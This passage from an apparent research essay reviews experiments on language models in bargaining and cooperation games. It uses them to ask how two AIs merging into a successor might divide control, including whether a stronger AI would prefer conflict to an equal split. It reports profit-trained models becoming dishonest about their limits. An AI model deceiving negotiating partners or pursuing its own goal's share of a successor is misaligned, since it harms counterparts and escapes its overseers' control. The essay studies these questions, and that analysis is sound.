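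So the model has learned something more general than the usual answer to one famous game, but it has also learned about self-interest. Of the features that the researchers could label as strategic, about two thirds concerned self-interest and one third fairness, and a single word in the prompt halved the model's giving. The dictator game also can't show what a model expects from others, since the recipient can't refuse.

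### Matching without communication

For a convention to settle a merger, two models have to arrive at the same answer independently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players succeed if they choose the same option from a list, so there is nothing to divide. The main comparison covered seven open models: Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B), Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72B), and GPT-oss (20B and 120B).

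When the instructions said only to pick an option, the models matched one another more often than people did. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose whatever was central in the list of options, while people relied more on cultural associations. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above. Models from the same family also matched more often than models from different families.

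More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. This fits Schelling's point that a player can't work out by reasoning alone which of several stable outcomes others expect.

Only one of the games in this study involves a division. It resembles the disc games that Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues ran with people, except that each player assigns every disc to one side or the other, and both lose a fifth of a disc's value if they disagree about it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss's choices with students' choices from an earlier experiment. The models played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 points on average, and the students paired with it earned 32.0. Both earned slightly less when the model was prompted to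 be greedy. The larger model therefore followed the convention that the layout suggested, even though its partners earned slightly more. This was hardly a sacrifice, because both players lose points when they disagree about a disc.

### Equal splits in open negotiation

Models that can talk to each other have less need of an unspoken convention. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models buy resources, such as wood and stone, from a common pool. Each model had private projects that earned points for particular mixes of resources. Each could send up to five messages before they bought simultaneously, and neither scored if together they bought more of any resource than the pool contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds, against copies of themselves and one another.

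Both models asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in 48.8% of those rounds they fell short of their best possible joint total. The researchers regard these equal splits as a shortcut that spares the models from finding out what each needs. However, averaged over all pairings, about 48% of all rounds fell short, so the rounds with equal splits fell short about as often as the rest. Equal amounts of wood also don't mean equal points, so these splits are only loosely related to an equal split of the 100 units.

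A further test suggests that the models split things equally partly because they lacked information about each other's projects. When GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects from the start, the share of rounds with both an equal split and a poor result fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. The pair still reached the best total only about half the time, because they tended to stick to an early plan. If models split equally mainly because they lack information, two AIs that could read each other's goals would have less reason to do so. The habit of talking about fairness seems stronger. The models appealed to fairness in about 17% of rounds and used threatening language in about 2%.

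The results without messages are less favourable to the training-data argument. In the games with the most conflict, models playing against copies of themselves bought too much in nearly four fifths of rounds. They could have avoided all of these failures by taking no more than half of each resource, though that might have left too little for the most valuable projects. Training on text in which people often split things equally evidently didn't lead these models to rely on equal splits with each other.

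Similar training didn't help once the models could talk, either. Where conflict was greatest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 80% of the best total, while two copies of Claude reached 64% and two copies of GPT-5 mini reached 68%.

### Reasoning and generosity

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers worry that this weakens the cooperative habits the models have learned. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four reasoning models with counterparts that answered directly. In the dictator game, all four reasoning models gave away less than their counterparts.

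| Without reasoning | Share given | With reasoning | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | o1 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | DeepSeek R1 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% |

The gap was often much larger in games with nothing to divide. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and o1 in 16. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one of the four tested with its reasoning both off and on. With reasoning on, its cooperation fell only from 100 trials to 96 in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 99 to 93 in a public-goods game, where players can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group.

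Prompted reasoning had a much stronger effect on GPT-4o, which cooperated in 96% of public-goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. The model generated those steps itself, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", so the drop in cooperation isn't surprising.

Reasoning had mixed effects on whether models refused unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 would accept was about 10% of the total. The minimum was 7% for the reasoning model o1, though its difference from GPT-4o could be due to chance, and 22% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Reasoning also raised Claude's minimum. When models could give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player, reasoning made the OpenAI and Gemini models less likely to do so and the DeepSeek and Claude models more likely. Reasoning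 made all four families punish less when a partner had not returned their generosity.

GPT-4o gave away half when it could have kept everything, but it would have accepted a tenth. A proposer who knew this could keep 90%. If B bargained like GPT-4o, it would offer equal splits but couldn't secure one for itself. DeepSeek R1 comes a little closer to the policy of refusal that Yudkowsky recommends, so reasoning doesn't always lead a model to accept any offer.

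*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a public-goods game that let players pay to reward or punish one another. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, averaging 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

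### What newer models do

These two studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later comparisons don't show a steady decline in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's smaller models, starting from 50% for GPT-4o mini, but rose across Google's, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48% of the time.

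A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The models were much more alike in coordination games. Affonso suggests that shared training text gives models similar strategic competence, while each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are. The comparison can't establish the cause, however. If this explanation is right, two models from different developers could identify the same split as conventional but differ in whether they follow it.

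Cooperation rates are also a poor guide to how models bargain. In Affonso's separate results for games about dividing a sum, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and demanded only 32% to 41% in a Nash demand game where incompatible demands left both players with nothing. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. When models played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and models that cooperated more did not demand less.

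Demands this low don't match the equal split. If two models each ask for 41 of 100 units, 18 go to nobody. Both could ask for up to 50 without conflict, so the models seem to be playing safe instead of relying on a shared expectation of half. But these are averages over ten rounds, and the most capable models played only against fixed programs, so some low demands may have been responses to a greedy opponent.

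The most recent of these studies, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only the prisoner's dilemma. Models played 20-round games against scripted partners. Among the older models, which did not use extended reasoning, Claude 3.5 cooperated most (57% of rounds) and GPT-4o least (43%). The newer reasoning models differed less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57%, GPT-5.2 at 54% and Gemini 3 at 52%. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

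The newer models differed most in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Facing a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. Otherwise, its choice also depended on the partner's facial expressions. A merger resembles a last round because neither side can afterwards punish the other for how it bargained. However, the models also differ in their training data, size and safety training, so de Melo and colleagues can't attribute the changes between generations to reasoning.

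Much of the evidence on reasoning therefore comes from games in which nobody divides anything:

| | Games with a division | Games without one |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Dictator, ultimatum | Public goods, trust |
| Aharon and colleagues | Assigning discs | Matching questions |
| Yao and colleagues | Shared pool of resources | None |
| Li and Shirado | Dictator, ultimatum | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods, two punishment games |
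| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Public goods with rewards and punishments |
| Affonso | Dictator, ultimatum, Nash demand, other negotiations | Prisoner's dilemmas, public goods and many others |
| De Melo and colleagues | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the games that involved dividing something, reasoning clearly reduced what models gave to a partner who could not refuse. This result measures generosity and is only weak evidence of what a model would ask of a partner who could refuse, which is what would matter in case 1.

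### When the fallbacks differ

To find out whether power or convention governs a model's bargaining, researchers would have to vary what each side gets without a deal. Most experiments set this to zero for both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, nine models bargained over supply contracts and were told that failing to agree would yield nothing. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes a bargaining game that varies the stakes, from $100 to $1 million, and the players' level of patience, but not their fallbacks. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, does define each side's best alternative to a deal and the set of deals that both sides would prefer to their alternatives, so the tools for such a test exist.

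In the closest experiment, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled as buyer and seller over the price of goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each model played both roles. Each side had a limit, the price at which it could trade on the open market instead, and the researchers drew new limits for every trial. The two sides exchanged messages and simultaneously named prices for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits.

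| Model | Both know both limits | Buyer doesn't know seller's limit | Seller doesn't know buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, all five models came close to dividing the surplus equally on average. This is consistent with prices following the fallbacks, but the averages don't prove that they do. For the rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. A pair that ignored the limits and always traded at $2.10 would also have divided the surplus equally on average. The models did take some account of the limits, since they rarely opened with a price beyond the other side's limit when they knew it.

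Price haggling also can't test the two kinds of equality against each other, because the buyer and seller see only the gap between their limits and have no larger total to split in half.

When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side did better, contrary to standard theory. Uninformed models opened with ambitious prices, and informed models conceded more than they had to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. If A behaved this way, knowing B's fallback would not help it get more of the surplus and might make it concede sooner.

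A brief search found no experiment that gave one model a fallback above half the total, as in case 2. Nobody seems to have measured how closely models' shares follow their fallbacks, as the Aberdeen experiment did for people. Researchers could run that experiment on models quite cheaply, using case 1's fallbacks in some games and case 2's in others. If the stronger model accepted half in both cases, it would be following the convention despite real harm to its assigned goal. If it accepted half only in case 1, it would be behaving like most of the Aberdeen students who split equally.

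There is some indirect evidence about what a reasoning model would do in case 2. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B began choosing the gamble almost exactly where its expected value exceeded the sure payment. An A that judged a war in the same way would reject an equal split, whereas a more cautious A might be nearly indifferent between the war and the split. Reasoning could therefore make a strong side less willing to accept half, even if it didn't change the model's views on fairness.

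### Training a model to win

Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied the effects of training for profit separately from those of reasoning, which they switched off. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the share of the surplus it won. After training as a buyer against an untrained seller, it pushed the average price down by about 45% of the surplus in the setting it had trained for. Training as a seller pushed the price up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. In the 47% case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers typically lost money by agreeing.

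The trained models also became less honest about their limits, although nothing in the reward referred to honesty. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices tended to land above the midpoint, in the seller's favor. The two sides also agreed less often, which wasted up to 14% of the possible gains. So training for profit weakened the convention without replacing it with an efficient division based on power.

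### How far this evidence reaches

These models had nothing at stake because the points and dollars existed only in the prompts, which usually assigned the model its role too. When GPT-4o gives away 50 of its 100 points, it loses nothing it was trained to pursue. The profit-trained Qwen model is a partial exception, and it gave away much less.

Models' training data also describes many of these games. Li and Shirado avoided telling models that a repeated game was repeated, partly because the models might have learned the published advice on how to play it. A model that offers half in the ultimatum game may be reproducing what it learned about how people play that game, and might not treat two AIs dividing control over a successor as the same kind of problem. The steering results from Zhang and colleagues are some evidence against this, but they also come from standard games.

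Most importantly, no experiment involved a merger. The models divided points or resources and kept the goals they already had, so none had to decide how much its own goal should count in a successor. Any habits today's models have may also change before such a decision arises, since Affonso found large changes between successive versions from the same developer.

One can read these results as evidence that the conventions are built in. Llama gave close to half by default in the dictator game, and researchers traced this partly to features connected with splitting and equality. Without being told to be fair, five recent models from three developers divided a surplus almost equally when they knew both sides' limits. The newest reasoning models cooperated about as much as their predecessors, and more reliably with partners who cooperated too. AIs descended from such models might begin negotiations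 with the same expectations, which would matter a great deal in case 1.

The conventions may instead fade once an agent is good at winning and has a reason to win. A single word halved the amount Llama gave, and reasoning reduced giving in all four model families that Li and Shirado tested. Modest training for profit moved prices by nearly half the surplus. An AI capable of negotiating a merger would probably have had far more such training.

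There is stronger evidence that generosity fades than that expectations do. In the profit experiments with the largest effects, the trained model learned to take more because it faced a fixed partner that tended to concede. In case 1, the same reward would teach A to ask for half if nearly all of its training partners insisted on half.
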